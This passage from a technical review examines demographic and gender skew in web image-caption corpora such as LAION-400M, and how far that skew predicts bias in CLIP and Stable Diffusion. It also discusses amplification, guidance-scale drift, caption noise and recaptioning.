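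Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, report that captions in LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en and DataComp-1B mention objects that blind people use, such as guide canes and Braille displays, 16 to 17 times less often than other everyday objects. That figure is probably too high. The researchers searched for about 15 names for each type of disability object but only two for each type of other object, then divided the mentions by the number of names. The extra names are probably rare, which would lower the average for disability objects. Dividing by the number of object types instead gives a gap of about two to one, which is probably too low because searching for more names would also have found more mentions of the other objects.

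### What to compare the counts with

Whether a group is over- or underrepresented depends on the target share. In LAION-400M, at least 56% of the boxes with a race label are labelled White and about 14% Black. If the target is an equal share for each of the seven groups, about 14%, White people have four times their share and Black people have almost exactly theirs. The 2020 US census counted about 58% of Americans as non-Hispanic White and about 12% as Black, so both groups are close to their shares of the US population. Compared with the world's population, most of which lives in Asia, White people are heavily overrepresented and the three Asian groups are underrepresented.

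The choice between equal shares and shares proportional to population matters just as much for countries. Girrbach and colleagues found 603,457 pictures of people in LAION-400M whose captions name the United States and 601,939 whose captions name India. These counts are nearly equal, but India has about four times as many people, so the United States has about four times as many pictures per resident. Equal shares make little sense as a target, because Tuvalu would need as many pictures as India.

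For eight of the 20 things they studied, such as hotels and roads, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the pictures with its share of the world's total. They called a country overrepresented if its share of the pictures was at least 1.5 times its real share, and underrepresented if it was less than two-thirds. Earlier research on language models used a factor of 3 instead of 1.5, which would flag fewer countries. In Re-LAION's English captions, an average of 33.8% of countries were underrepresented and 32.4% overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented. A country's number of pictures correlated much more closely with the size of its economy (0.84) than with its population (0.26).

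Comparing a corpus with the raw web pages it came from helps show which skews its makers are responsible for. If the raw pages have the same skew, the filter did not cause it. But a corpus that copied the web perfectly would pass this test and still contain the web's own distortions, which a comparison with census data can reveal. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb and other sources. Women looked younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between working men and women. The gap was widest in prestigious jobs such as doctor and chief executive, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*.

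For crime words in captions, an equal rate for every group is a more sensible target than real-world crime rates, even if those differ between groups. Men make up roughly 80% of the single-gender pictures with crime words in LAION-400M but more than 90% of the world's prisoners, so matching the prison population would mean linking men with crime even more often. That would be a poor standard for a model that classifies portraits, because a man's face is no evidence that he has committed a crime. Prison populations also partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

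The right target can also depend on who will use the model. Few people own a guide cane, so a corpus that matched the population would contain few pictures of guide canes. But a blind person who uses an app to find things around the house needs the model to recognise them.

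## How well corpus statistics predict model behaviour

A skewed corpus does harm mostly through the models trained on it. To measure how much of the skew a model learns, researchers need corpus counts and model measurements for the same concepts. For years they lacked the corpus counts, so they compared models with outside figures such as US employment statistics. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in LAION-400M, which let them compare corpus and model directly, for gender and for thousands of words.

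### A regression across thousands of words

The words came from two published lists. One has 3,488 social categories, mostly roles and occupations such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The other, called So-B-IT, has 405 keywords on subjects such as appearance and healthcare. Dropping words that were missing from a standard dictionary or appeared in fewer than 100 captions left 2,261 words from the first list and 356 from the second.

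For each word $c$, they collected the captions that contain it, kept those whose pictures show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women. They then measured how far two kinds of model lean towards women or men for the same word. For CLIP, the measure was a standardised difference of cosine similarities:

$$d(c)=\frac{\bar s_F(c)-\bar s_M(c)}{\mathrm{sd}(c)}$$

Here $\bar s_F(c)$ is CLIP's average score for the word $c$ with a set of pictures of women, $\bar s_M(c)$ is the same average for a set of pictures of men, and $\mathrm{sd}(c)$ is the standard deviation of the scores over both sets together. A positive value means CLIP places the word closer to pictures of women. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all the words on the same scale.

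The researchers gave Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 and 1.4 prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They kept only pictures that showed exactly one person with a recognisable gender, and aimed for 100 per word from each version, or 742,000 in total. They then measured the share of these pictures that showed women.

Finally, they fitted a straight line that predicts the model's lean from the corpus share, and calculated how well it fits:

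$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (y_c-\hat y_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c-\bar y)^2}$$

In this formula, $y_c$ is the model's lean for word $c$, $\hat y_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average lean over all words. An $R^2$ of 0 means the line predicts no better than the average does, and an $R^2$ of 1 means every word lies exactly on the line.

With the first word list, $R^2$ for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 0.71 on test pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 on two other picture sets. Results for 12 CLIP models followed the same pattern. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, $R^2$ was 0.64 and 0.63. The fit was weaker for the So-B-IT words, probably because many are adjectives that often describe things other than people.

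### What the 60–70% means

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the corpus counts predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. The percentage is the share of variance across words that the counts explain, so it measures how well they predict which words lean further towards women or men than others. With an $R^2$ of 0.64, the line's typical error is still 60% of the error from guessing the average for every word, since $\sqrt{1-0.64}=0.6$.

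$R^2$ also does not measure how biased the model is overall. If a model showed women exactly half as often as the corpus did for every word, all the words would lie on a straight line and $R^2$ would still be 1.

The result also does not mean that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias, because the line compares different words in one corpus, not the same word before and after the corpus changes. A model can also learn associations indirectly. If captions with "nurse" often contain "caring", and "caring" often appears with women, a model could still connect nurses with women after a developer had balanced the pictures of nurses. Girrbach and colleagues think such indirect links are the most promising explanation for what their line does not explain, but they have not tested this. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 also process prompts with a text encoder that OpenAI trained on its own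 data, and changing LAION's pairs would not affect that encoder.

A good fit doesn't show that a model learned its bias from the corpus being measured. Both versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, yet counts from LAION-400M predicted their output about as well as they predicted CLIP's bias on images from outside the corpus. The researchers had expected the two corpora to have similar content because both come from the web. Counts from another English-language web corpus might predict the models' behaviour nearly as well.

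Words far from the fitted line tend to deviate toward men, a consistent pattern that random noise would not produce. Many words that appear mostly with women in the corpus still made Stable Diffusion generate mostly men, and words that appear about equally with both genders tended to lean male in CLIP. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points, so the assumption of a linear relationship is not the main source of error.

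Within 59 crime words and within 42 personality-trait words, two groups that matter a great deal to auditors, the corpus share and CLIP's lean had only a low positive correlation. Nearly all the crime words lean male in both the corpus and the model, which leaves little variation to explain. The counts correctly predicted that CLIP would associate crime with men, but poorly predicted which crime words it would associate with men most strongly.

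For race, the results were inconclusive because too few captions pair any given word with people who are not White. If a word appears in 100 captions and a group makes up 3% of the people, the expected number of pictures pairing the two is three, and chance alone could easily produce anything from none to seven. Missing and disputed race labels make such small counts even less reliable. So the regression has no result to match the corpus's strongest association, which is between crime words and people perceived as Middle Eastern. Birhane and colleagues found that models label Black and Latino faces "criminal" more often than White faces, but nobody has shown how closely such errors follow the counts in the corpus.

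### The bias amplification paradox

A model amplifies a bias if its output is more skewed than its training data. If women make up $T$ percent of the training pictures for an occupation and $G$ percent of the generated ones, the amplification relative to an even split is

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar measured how closely Stable Diffusion's output matches its training data in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). They found captions in LAION-2B-en that mention an occupation and used a version of CLIP to label the perceived gender of the people in the pictures. They then compared the gender shares with those in pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from short prompts naming the same occupations. The model seemed to amplify the bias considerably. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana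 Sambandham and colleagues (2026), reports that women made up 25% of the training pictures for "engineer" and about 10% of the generated ones.

This exaggeration is puzzling, because developers train such a model to reproduce its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar traced most of the gap to differences between their prompts and the training captions. Their prompts were short and did not mention gender, while the captions were more detailed and often did. The training images with "engineer" in the caption therefore include many captioned "female engineer", and the model learns from those what to draw for "female engineer", which is a different prompt from "engineer".

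Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that 40% of the captions with "engineer" state a gender, perhaps because people mention it more when it is unexpected, and that 46% of those pictures show women. Of the other 60%, only 11% show women. Overall, the share of women is

$$0.4\times 46\%+0.6\times 11\%=25\%$$

A model that reproduced its data perfectly would generate images of women 11% of the time for the plain prompt "engineer". An auditor who compared this with 25% would wrongly report a 14-point amplification.

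To make a fair comparison, an auditor can leave out the captions that state a gender, or keep only those worded much like the prompt. According to *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025), much of the amplification disappeared but some remained when Seshadri, Singh and Elazar allowed for the difference in wording. Smith and colleagues still give the uncorrected figures for "engineer" as their example of amplification.

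Roos and colleagues point out a related mistake in some well-known studies, which compare generated pictures with employment statistics and call the difference amplification. A model that draws fewer women engineers than there are in the workforce may have exaggerated an imbalance in its training data or may only have copied it. The data needs fixing if the model copied the imbalance, but changing the data may not be enough if the model exaggerated it.

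The same mismatch affects the regression. Girrbach and colleagues counted every caption that contains a word, including those that state a gender, but their prompts did not state one. This may be one reason why words that appear mostly with women still produced pictures of men. The mismatch also means that changing the captions can change a model's output even if the pictures stay the same. In the invented example, deleting the gender words from every caption would raise the share of women among pictures captioned "engineer" with no gender word from 11% to 25%.

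### From internal associations to search results

The standardised difference for CLIP measures intrinsic bias, which is bias in the model's internal representations before anyone applies it to a task. People use CLIP to search and classify pictures, so lowering the score is useful only if the search and classification results also become less biased.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues tested this on two of OpenAI's CLIP models and Salesforce's BLIP-2 in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025). In one experiment, they used 1,000 portraits of Black women, made by blending photographs from the Chicago Face Database. They gave each portrait an intrinsic score by comparing its similarity to 25 very positive words with its similarity to 25 very negative ones, using the same kind of standardised difference. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best matches for the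 portrait from about 20,000 sentences of the form "This is the word happy", and averaged how positive people had rated those words. They calculated the rank correlation between the two scores over the 1,000 portraits.

The researchers repeated the experiment for six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women). In other versions, they used text to retrieve pictures or counted how often each group appeared in the results. Across 114 analyses, the correlation averaged 0.83. Of these analyses, 42 were baselines, which tested, for instance, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The baselines did not inflate the result, because the correlation in the four experiments on bias averaged 0.82. Portraits of Black women had the most negative associations overall, followed by portraits of Black men.

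A high correlation is unsurprising because the model ranks the sentences by the same cosine similarities that go into the intrinsic score. Ghate and colleagues reply that the correlation is not automatic, since its strength varied between groups. In one experiment with BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men. But each correlation compares items within one group, so it shows that portraits with more negative associations retrieve more negative words, not how much of the gap between, say, Black and White women carries over to the search results.

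The researchers also report that bias carries over more strongly in larger models. For White women, the correlation between a portrait's associations and its retrieved words was 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model and 0.88 in the larger one. This is weak evidence for a trend because it compares only two sizes of one model.

Intrinsic scores are much less reliable once developers have trained a model further for a particular task. Ghate and colleagues cite research on language models in which reducing intrinsic bias before this fine-tuning did little to reduce discriminatory results afterwards. They also cite Cabello and colleagues (2023), who found no consistent link between intrinsic bias and discriminatory results in fine-tuned vision-language models. So a change to the data that lowers CLIP's intrinsic bias will probably make its search results less biased too, but anyone who fine-tunes the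 model needs to test the fine-tuned version.

### Generation settings change the output too

Text-to-image models have settings that affect who appears in the pictures, even though the training data and the trained network stay the same. The best studied is the guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon(x,c)$, and one with an empty prompt, $\epsilon(x,\varnothing)$. The program then combines them:

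$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon(x,c)-\epsilon(x,\varnothing)\big]$$

With a guidance scale $w$ of 1, the guided prediction equals the model's prediction with the prompt. Users normally choose a higher value, which exaggerates the differences between the predictions with and without the prompt. If the model associates "engineer" with men more strongly than it does an empty prompt, guidance exaggerates that difference too.

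An idealised case shows how. Let $O_\varnothing$ be the odds of a woman (women divided by men) with an empty prompt, and $O_1$ the odds with the prompt at $w=1$. If gender were the only thing that guidance acted on, the odds at scale $w$ would be

$$O_w=O_\varnothing\left(\frac{O_1}{O_\varnothing}\right)^{w}$$

Suppose an empty prompt gives equal numbers of women and men, and a particular prompt gives 30% women at guidance weight $w=1$. The share of women then falls to about 16% at $w=2$ and 7% at $w=3$. The share falls less in real models because guidance acts on everything in the picture.

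*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how demographic shares drift across five guidance scales for 33 occupations. In FLUX.2, a recent open model, the highest and lowest shares of women for an occupation differed by 15.9 percentage points on average. Models that others had already debiased drifted too. One version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for equal gender shares at a scale of 7.5, varied by 19.3 points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5. For four racial groups in Stable Diffusion 3, the range was 20.2 points.

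The drift favours men. In FLUX.2, guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96.2% of the tests with mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% of those with mostly female ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the empty prompt, which produces more women than men. Under the formula, if an empty prompt gives 61% women and an occupation gives 55% at $w=1$, guidance pushes the occupation towards men because it is already more male than the empty prompt. Shifting the empty prompt towards men reduced the imbalance, which is good evidence for the explanation because the trained network stayed the same.

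Guidance probably accounts for some of the amplification that remains after matching captions to prompts. It does not account for most of the models' gender skew. Kim and colleagues split the total bias into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Q^{w}-T}_{\text{total bias}}=\underbrace{Q^{w}-Q^{\text{ref}}}_{\text{guidance bias}}+\underbrace{Q^{\text{ref}}-T}_{\text{model bias}}$$

$Q^w$ is a group's share at scale $w$, $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is its share at a reference scale, and $T$ is the target, here 50%. Correcting the guidance roughly halved the drift in FLUX.2, from 15.9 to 8.4 points. But at the worst scale, the share of women in an average occupation was still 36 points from an even split, down from 44.3.

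Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their lawyer prompt produced consistently masculine pictures and their librarian prompt consistently feminine ones at every guidance scale. For each prompt, they found the scale where the gender split was furthest from even, and counted a gap clearly above 10 points as a violation. The lawyer and librarian prompts exceeded this threshold, with gaps of at least 37 and 41 points. The result for the scientist prompt was inconclusive, with a gap between 7 and 17 points. These figures come from a small model trained to predict the result without generating every picture, and it was least accurate for the scientist prompt at the highest scale. The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results, since the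 librarian was "friendly" and worked at a "cozy" library.

Roos and colleagues trained models on deliberately skewed sets of coloured digits and faces, and tested Stable Diffusion. They found that settings other than guidance, such as the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise added during generation, could also strengthen or weaken a bias without any change to the trained model. A developer who changes the data and the settings together therefore can't tell which made the difference.

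### Which evidence to trust

The studies so far offer three kinds of evidence that data shapes a model. Correlation across concepts, as in the regression by Girrbach and colleagues, is the weakest for predicting the effect of changing the data, because nobody changed it. But it covers thousands of words at once and can show an auditor where to look first.

Comparisons of released models are better, since the models learned from different corpora. Birhane and colleagues compared 14 CLIP models, and Ghate's earlier study covered 131. But the developers of those models also chose different training lengths, batch sizes and filters. A large number of models helps only if these choices vary independently of the corpus, and they often don't. For example, if a laboratory trains all its models on its own data with its own methods, no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of the data from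 those of the methods.

The strongest evidence comes from training two models, one on the original corpus and one on the changed corpus, with the same architecture, number of training examples and settings. Google DeepMind came close to this in an experiment that varied only the number of image-text pairs. If a filter removes half of the pairs, a third model trained on a random half is needed to separate the effect of the filter from the effect of having less data.

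Even paired runs can mislead, because two models trained on identical data still differ a little. Training starts from random numbers and processes the image-text pairs in random order. If a bias score varies between such runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference in score between one model from each corpus has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ through chance alone. Researchers could estimate $\sigma$ by repeating the runs, but training is expensive, so many train each model once or use small models. Small models may respond differently from large ones, as they did in the comparison by Birhane and colleagues.

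### A test for displacement

A single score can't detect displacement, where bias moves to another measure, group or task. In an extreme case, a developer might delete every picture of a group that often appears with insulting captions. A test that counts insulting outputs would then show an improvement, but the model could no longer recognise or draw the group.

To test for displacement, a researcher measures bias $b_k$ on several measures $k$, before and after the change, and calculates

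$$\Delta_k=b_k^{\text{after}}-b_k^{\text{before}}$$

Each $b_k$ should be a distance from a stated target, so that overshooting also counts as bias. If the target is 50% and the share of women among generated engineers goes from 10% to 90%, the bias is still 40 points. A $\Delta_k$ is clearly positive or negative if its size exceeds the chance variation between repeated training runs. The change has reduced bias if at least one $\Delta_k$ is clearly negative and none is clearly positive. It has displaced bias if some are clearly negative and others are clearly positive.

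The measures should cover several groups, including combinations such as Black women, and more than one task, such as classification, retrieval and image generation. They should also cover different types of bias. Smith and colleagues distinguish six in text-to-image models:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some groups appear more often than others | A neutral prompt for an occupation gives mostly men |
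| Stereotyping | The model adds traits or roles that nobody asked for | "A person stealing" gives people with dark skin |
| Amplification | The output is more skewed than the training data | Fewer women engineers than in matching training pictures |
| Composition | The model swaps people's roles | "Boy feeding woman" gives a woman feeding a boy |
| Censorship | A safety filter blocks some identities | A system refuses to show a person with bipolar disorder |
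| Fidelity | Pictures of some groups contain more errors | A White torso with Black limbs |

A change that fixes the first type can easily miss the second. For example, a model might draw equal numbers of men and women as doctors but give stethoscopes only to the men.

Smith and colleagues also found that most studies state an ideal, such as equal shares, without saying how close a model must come to meet it. Researchers testing for displacement should set this margin and the generation settings before they see the results. They should either use the same settings for both models or, as Rahman and colleagues do, report the worst result across a range of settings.

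Using more measures raises the chance of detecting displacement, but also the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm risk on each, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A small increase on one of many measures is therefore weak evidence of displacement until a second pair of training runs shows the same increase.

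## Captions that do not describe the image, and what rewriting them does

A developer can change what a model learns by rewriting only the captions. Many alt-texts describe their images badly or not at all, which makes models less accurate, and some insult the people shown. Captions written by a model avoid many of these errors but introduce new errors and stereotypes.

### Kinds of caption noise

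*Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) shows 20 image-text pairs drawn at random from the part of CommonPool that CLIP filtering, the usual remedy for noise, would discard. They include an example of each main kind of caption that does not describe its image.

| Kind of noise | Alt-text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or placeholder text | "image8.JPG" | Children in a school gym |
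| Text written for search engines | "Christmas Hat Face Expression Gold Earring Funny Cartoon Ear Stud" (part of a longer string) | A pair of emoji earrings |
| Text about something outside the picture | "3 formas de pedir la mano de tu novia" (three ways to propose to your girlfriend) | A stack of wooden pallets |
| Text that leaves out the people shown | "hair oil" | A hairdresser styling a woman's long blonde hair |

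These kinds of captions overlap. The earring text names the product, but also includes a dozen other words that shoppers might search for. Sometimes the image, rather than the text, is a placeholder. One alt-text in the sample describes a woman's long-sleeved shirt, but the crawler had saved a shop's loading logo.

### How common the noise is

Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular home pages, in which 22.1% of images had no alt-text and 10.9% of the alt-texts were non-descriptive. WebAIM, a web-accessibility organisation, repeats this survey every year. The non-descriptive share was 16.8% in WebAIM (2019), 14.6% in the 2024 edition and 13.4% in WebAIM (2025). *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*, by Wissiak, gives 10.8% for 2026.

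These figures are a poor guide to a training corpus. WebAIM counts file names and words such as "image" or "blank", but also any alt-text that repeats the text next to it, which may describe the picture well. It does not count "hair oil" or the proposal advice. It also covers only popular home pages, while a corpus draws on all kinds of pages.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how often captions fail to match their images. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from standard test sets. For every pair in five corpora, they searched the caption for these concepts and used an image-tagging model to find them in the picture. They counted a pair as misaligned if no concept appeared in both. In LAION-400M, 5.3% of pairs were misaligned, or 22 million. The rate was 14.3% for LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of attractive pictures like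 those used to train Stable Diffusion, and 36.5% for a corpus of Flickr photographs whose text had not been filtered for quality.

The researchers also checked 200 random pairs from each of four corpora by hand. They judged 7% of the LAION-400M captions irrelevant to their pictures, which supports the automatic figure, though with a sample of 200 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

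Both methods pass a pair if the caption and image share even one concept. A portrait of a woman passes with a caption that contains "woman" and a string of sexual keywords, and a picture of people in a room passes with a caption that mentions only the furniture. The 5% to 7% therefore covers only the captions in LAION-400M that are unrelated to their images, and the share that describe people badly must be higher.

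For CommonPool, the closest figure is a CLIP score. Nguyen and colleagues found that the original captions averaged 0.208, while model-written captions for the same images averaged 0.251.

### From noise to harm

Text written for search engines is a likely source of the worst pairs. Site owners can attract visitors by attaching popular search terms to any picture, and some of the most popular terms are sexual. This would explain why Birhane and colleagues found ordinary portraits with pornographic keywords in LAION-400M. Any accurate words in such a caption can raise the pair's score enough to pass a CLIP filter, and a model trained on the pair then learns the keywords as well as the accurate words.

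Noisy captions also mislead an auditor who reads only the text. One caption that Birhane and colleagues scored for hate begins "shut up and be a don like nancy" and advertises a printed T-shirt. It scored 0.559 for targeted speech, enough to count towards their combined rate, though it attacks nobody in the picture. Text searches can miss relevant images too. A search of the captions for women or hairdressers would miss the salon picture captioned "hair oil". Girrbach and colleagues say they labelled the people in the pictures instead of relying on captions because alt-text gives poor information. A partial solution that takes less work is to count a concept only where it appears in the caption and an image tagger also detects it, as Udandarao and colleagues did.

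### Do the errors average out?

Google's ALIGN researchers argued that correct captions outweigh wrong ones in a large enough corpus. This argument is part of what Birhane and colleagues call the "scale beats noise" narrative. A simple formula shows which errors the argument holds for.

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of captions is wrong. Let $a_g$ be how often a word appears in the correct captions of group $g$, and $b_g$ how often it appears in the wrong ones. The word's overall rate for the group is $(1-\varepsilon)a_g+\varepsilon b_g$, and the gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is

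$$p_A-p_B=(1-\varepsilon)(a_A-a_B)+\varepsilon(b_A-b_B)$$

If wrong captions contain the same mixture of words for both groups, they shrink real differences between the groups slightly and create no false ones. If the mixture differs, they add a false difference that does not shrink as the number of pictures grows. Suppose 7% of captions are wrong and a sexual keyword appears in 10% of the wrong captions of women, 1% of the wrong captions of men and none of the correct captions. The keyword then appears with 0.7% of the pictures of women and 0.07% of the pictures of men. It is ten times as common for women whether there are 100,000 pictures of each group (700 against 70) or 100 million (700,000 against 70,000).

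In LAION-400M the mixture does seem to differ, since hateful and pornographic text is more common beside women.

Even for plain accuracy, scale makes up for only part of the noise. Nguyen and colleagues compared models trained on all of CommonPool's original captions with models trained on the best-scoring 30%. With a pool of 12.8 million pairs, accuracy on ImageNet was 2.5% for the full pool and 5.1% for the filtered one. With 1.28 billion pairs it was 45.9% and 57.8%. The filtered data went from twice as good to about a quarter better, so the noise did matter less, but at the largest size it still cost 12 points. (The largest models also had a stronger architecture, so size was not the only thing that changed.)

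Random caption noise should lower accuracy on rare subjects about as much as on common ones. Udandarao and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a concept rises by a roughly constant amount each time the concept becomes ten times as frequent. For one LAION-400M model, accuracy was 56% for concepts with 100 to 1,000 matching pairs and 65% for those with 1,000 to 10,000. At that rate, losing 7% of a concept's captions would lower accuracy by about 0.3 points, however common the concept is. But if nine in ten captions for one region's food or dress were useless, accuracy on those subjects would fall by about 9 points. These estimates are rough because the study compared different concepts and did not change the captions for any one of them.

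### What recaptioning gains

In recaptioning, a captioning model writes a new caption for each picture. The developer can replace every caption or only the poor ones. Nguyen and colleagues tried both, using BLIP2. For their best mixture at 128 million pairs, they kept the original text for the best-scoring 30% of pictures and used BLIP2 captions for the rest. They then discarded the BLIP2 pairs that fell below the same CLIP threshold, which left about half of them.

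This mixture raised ImageNet accuracy from 27.3% to 31.7%, and average accuracy on 38 tasks from 32.8% to 36.8%, compared with training on the filtered original captions alone. The score for finding the right image for a text, or the right text for an image, nearly doubled. At 1.28 billion pairs, the ImageNet gain shrank to two points, and using only BLIP2 captions lowered ImageNet accuracy by about five points.

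Most of the mixture's gain on ImageNet came from the extra pictures it made usable. When the researchers changed only the captions on the same 38 million pictures, ImageNet accuracy fell by about one point and the 38-task average rose by about two. Retrieval still improved by more than half. On 41 million LAION pairs, which had already passed a strict filter, BLIP2 captions and the original ones gave nearly the same results.

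Nguyen and colleagues think a lack of variety in the captions limits the method at large scale. BLIP2 captions usually contain more visual detail than alt-texts, but a million of them contain fewer distinct phrases than a million alt-texts. This gap widens as the corpus grows.

Recaptioning has since become common practice. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) rewrote the captions of all 1.3 billion pairs in DataComp-1B, using a prompt that asked the model to be as descriptive as possible. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that captions with a fixed structure make image generators follow prompts more closely. The dataset's images were also selected to include fewer online products and to be more attractive than those in Re-LAION, so the two corpora differ in more than their captions.

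In 2026, *MONET* used four captioning models, because a single one gives every caption the same style. In a trial on ImageNet pictures, it trained four image generators, each on captions from a different captioner, and a fifth on a mixture. The fifth generator's pictures matched their prompts best, but the test prompts came equally from the same four captioners, which favoured the generator that had trained on all of them. On a measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, the fifth generator did worst, and the one trained on the wordiest captions did best.

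### What it costs

Nguyen and colleagues spent 4,740 GPU-hours captioning the 1.28 billion pictures, about five times what it took to train one model on them. Longer captions took far more computing time. Recaptioning the 104 million pictures in *MONET* took about 79% of the 175,000 GPU-hours spent on it, roughly 350 times as much computing time per picture, though on different hardware.

New captions can also be false. In the random sample from CommonPool, BLIP2 gave a house with a swimming pool a street address in Palm Beach that doesn't match the one in the alt-text. Another captioner, OpenCLIP-CoCa, identified the person in a portrait as the actor Tilda Swinton at a film festival, while three other models described a man in a suit or on a chair. Captioning models learn from web captions, so they learn to imitate them, including by adding details that nobody could know from the picture.

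Some captioners lose information instead. For a picture of trays in a Turkish sweet shop, only one of five captions used the word "baklava". The others mentioned pastries, treats or "food items". This is a mild case of what Katzman and colleagues call erasing.

Recaptioning should remove most slurs and stray sexual keywords if the model receives only the image. Some methods also give it the old caption, which can reintroduce abusive words. The descriptions of people that Girrbach and colleagues generated for LAION-400M were positive in tone overall and seldom mentioned crime.

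### Who benefits from the new captions

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well their models recognised the gender of people in the FairFace portraits. They compared three models, trained on original captions, BLIP2 captions or both. The table gives the percentage correct for three of the seven racial groups.

| Training captions | Black men | Black women | White men | White women | East Asian men | East Asian women |
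|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0 | 20.3 | 88.8 | 47.1 | 81.3 | 56.8 |
| BLIP2 | 87.2 | 36.9 | 73.7 | 70.8 | 64.0 | 78.4 |
| Both | 90.5 | 32.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 81.9 |

The researchers correctly present this as an improvement for women, the disadvantaged group. The first model misclassified most women as men. With BLIP2 captions, accuracy for women rose in all seven groups, and by more than it fell for men.

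But White women gained more than Black women. The gap between them grew from 27 points with the original captions to 34 with BLIP2 captions and 42 with both. The models trained on new captions still labelled most Black women as men. The change therefore reduced a gender gap but widened a racial one, which is displacement if the result holds up. The evidence comes from one preliminary test, and the training runs weren't repeated to measure how much the figures vary by chance. The first two models also trained on partly different pictures, because each used the 30% that scored best with its own captions.

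### Richer captions and gender stereotypes

In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) asked whether more detailed captions are also more stereotyped. They compared COCO's short human-written captions with three enriched versions. ShareGPT4V uses a large vision-language model to describe the image at length. FuseCap combines the human caption with the output of object detectors and similar tools, and CapsFusion merges the human caption with one from BLIP. They then trained a captioning model on each version and evaluated the captions it wrote for new images.

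Their main bias score, LIC, measures how much a caption gives away about a person's gender without stating it. Researchers first hide words such as "woman" and "he". They train a classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining words, and train a second classifier on human captions of the same pictures. If $A$ is the percentage of correct guesses,

$$\mathrm{LIC}=A_{\text{tested captions}}-A_{\text{human captions}}$$

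If the classifier were right 60% of the time with human captions and 77.4% with enriched ones, LIC would be 17.4. Invented detail has a simpler measure, the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the picture.

| Captions | Average length in tokens | LIC | Captions with an invented object | LIC after training | Invented object after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 11 | 0 | 0% | 5.5 | 4.7% |
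| CapsFusion | 17 | 1.2 | 3.5% | 6.3 | 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 40 | 14.3 | 9.2% | 17.3 | 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 17.4 | 20.7% | 14.3 | 21.5% |

COCO's captions have an LIC of 0 because they are the baseline and are compared with themselves, so the score does not show that they are free of bias. Hirota and colleagues cite earlier work showing that COCO is skewed towards men and that models trained on it write stereotyped captions, such as saying that a woman is wearing a pink dress when she isn't.

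A high LIC does not always indicate stereotyping either. An accurate mention of a beard would help the classifier, and a longer caption has room for more such clues. But length can't fully explain the scores, because FuseCap's captions are a quarter as long as ShareGPT4V's and score nearly as high. Length matters more for invented objects. ShareGPT4V's captions mention many more things, and only 5.7% of the objects they mention are absent from the picture. In one example, a person wrote that a girl was sitting at a table with sandwiches and milk. ShareGPT4V's caption said she had a fork, placed a man on a couch behind her and suggested a family meal.

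The models trained on FuseCap and ShareGPT4V inherited both problems. Their LIC scores were about three times that of the model trained on human captions, and they invented objects far more often. There is less support in the figures for Hirota and colleagues' claim that models also amplify the bias in enriched captions. For ShareGPT4V, LIC fell after training. The largest rise, 5.5 points, was for the model trained on human captions, so some amplification seems to come from training a captioner on any captions.

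The study does not compare richer captions with alt-text, which would be the most useful comparison for a developer with a web corpus. Its baseline is careful human writing, because the researchers considered LAION's captions too poor to serve as a reference. Richer captions could therefore be more stereotyped than COCO's and still less harmful than the alt-text they replace. The study also tested only gender, and only models that write captions. If an image generator is trained on 166-token captions but prompted with five words, that large mismatch in length can itself change who appears in the pictures.

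### Replacing names with "person"

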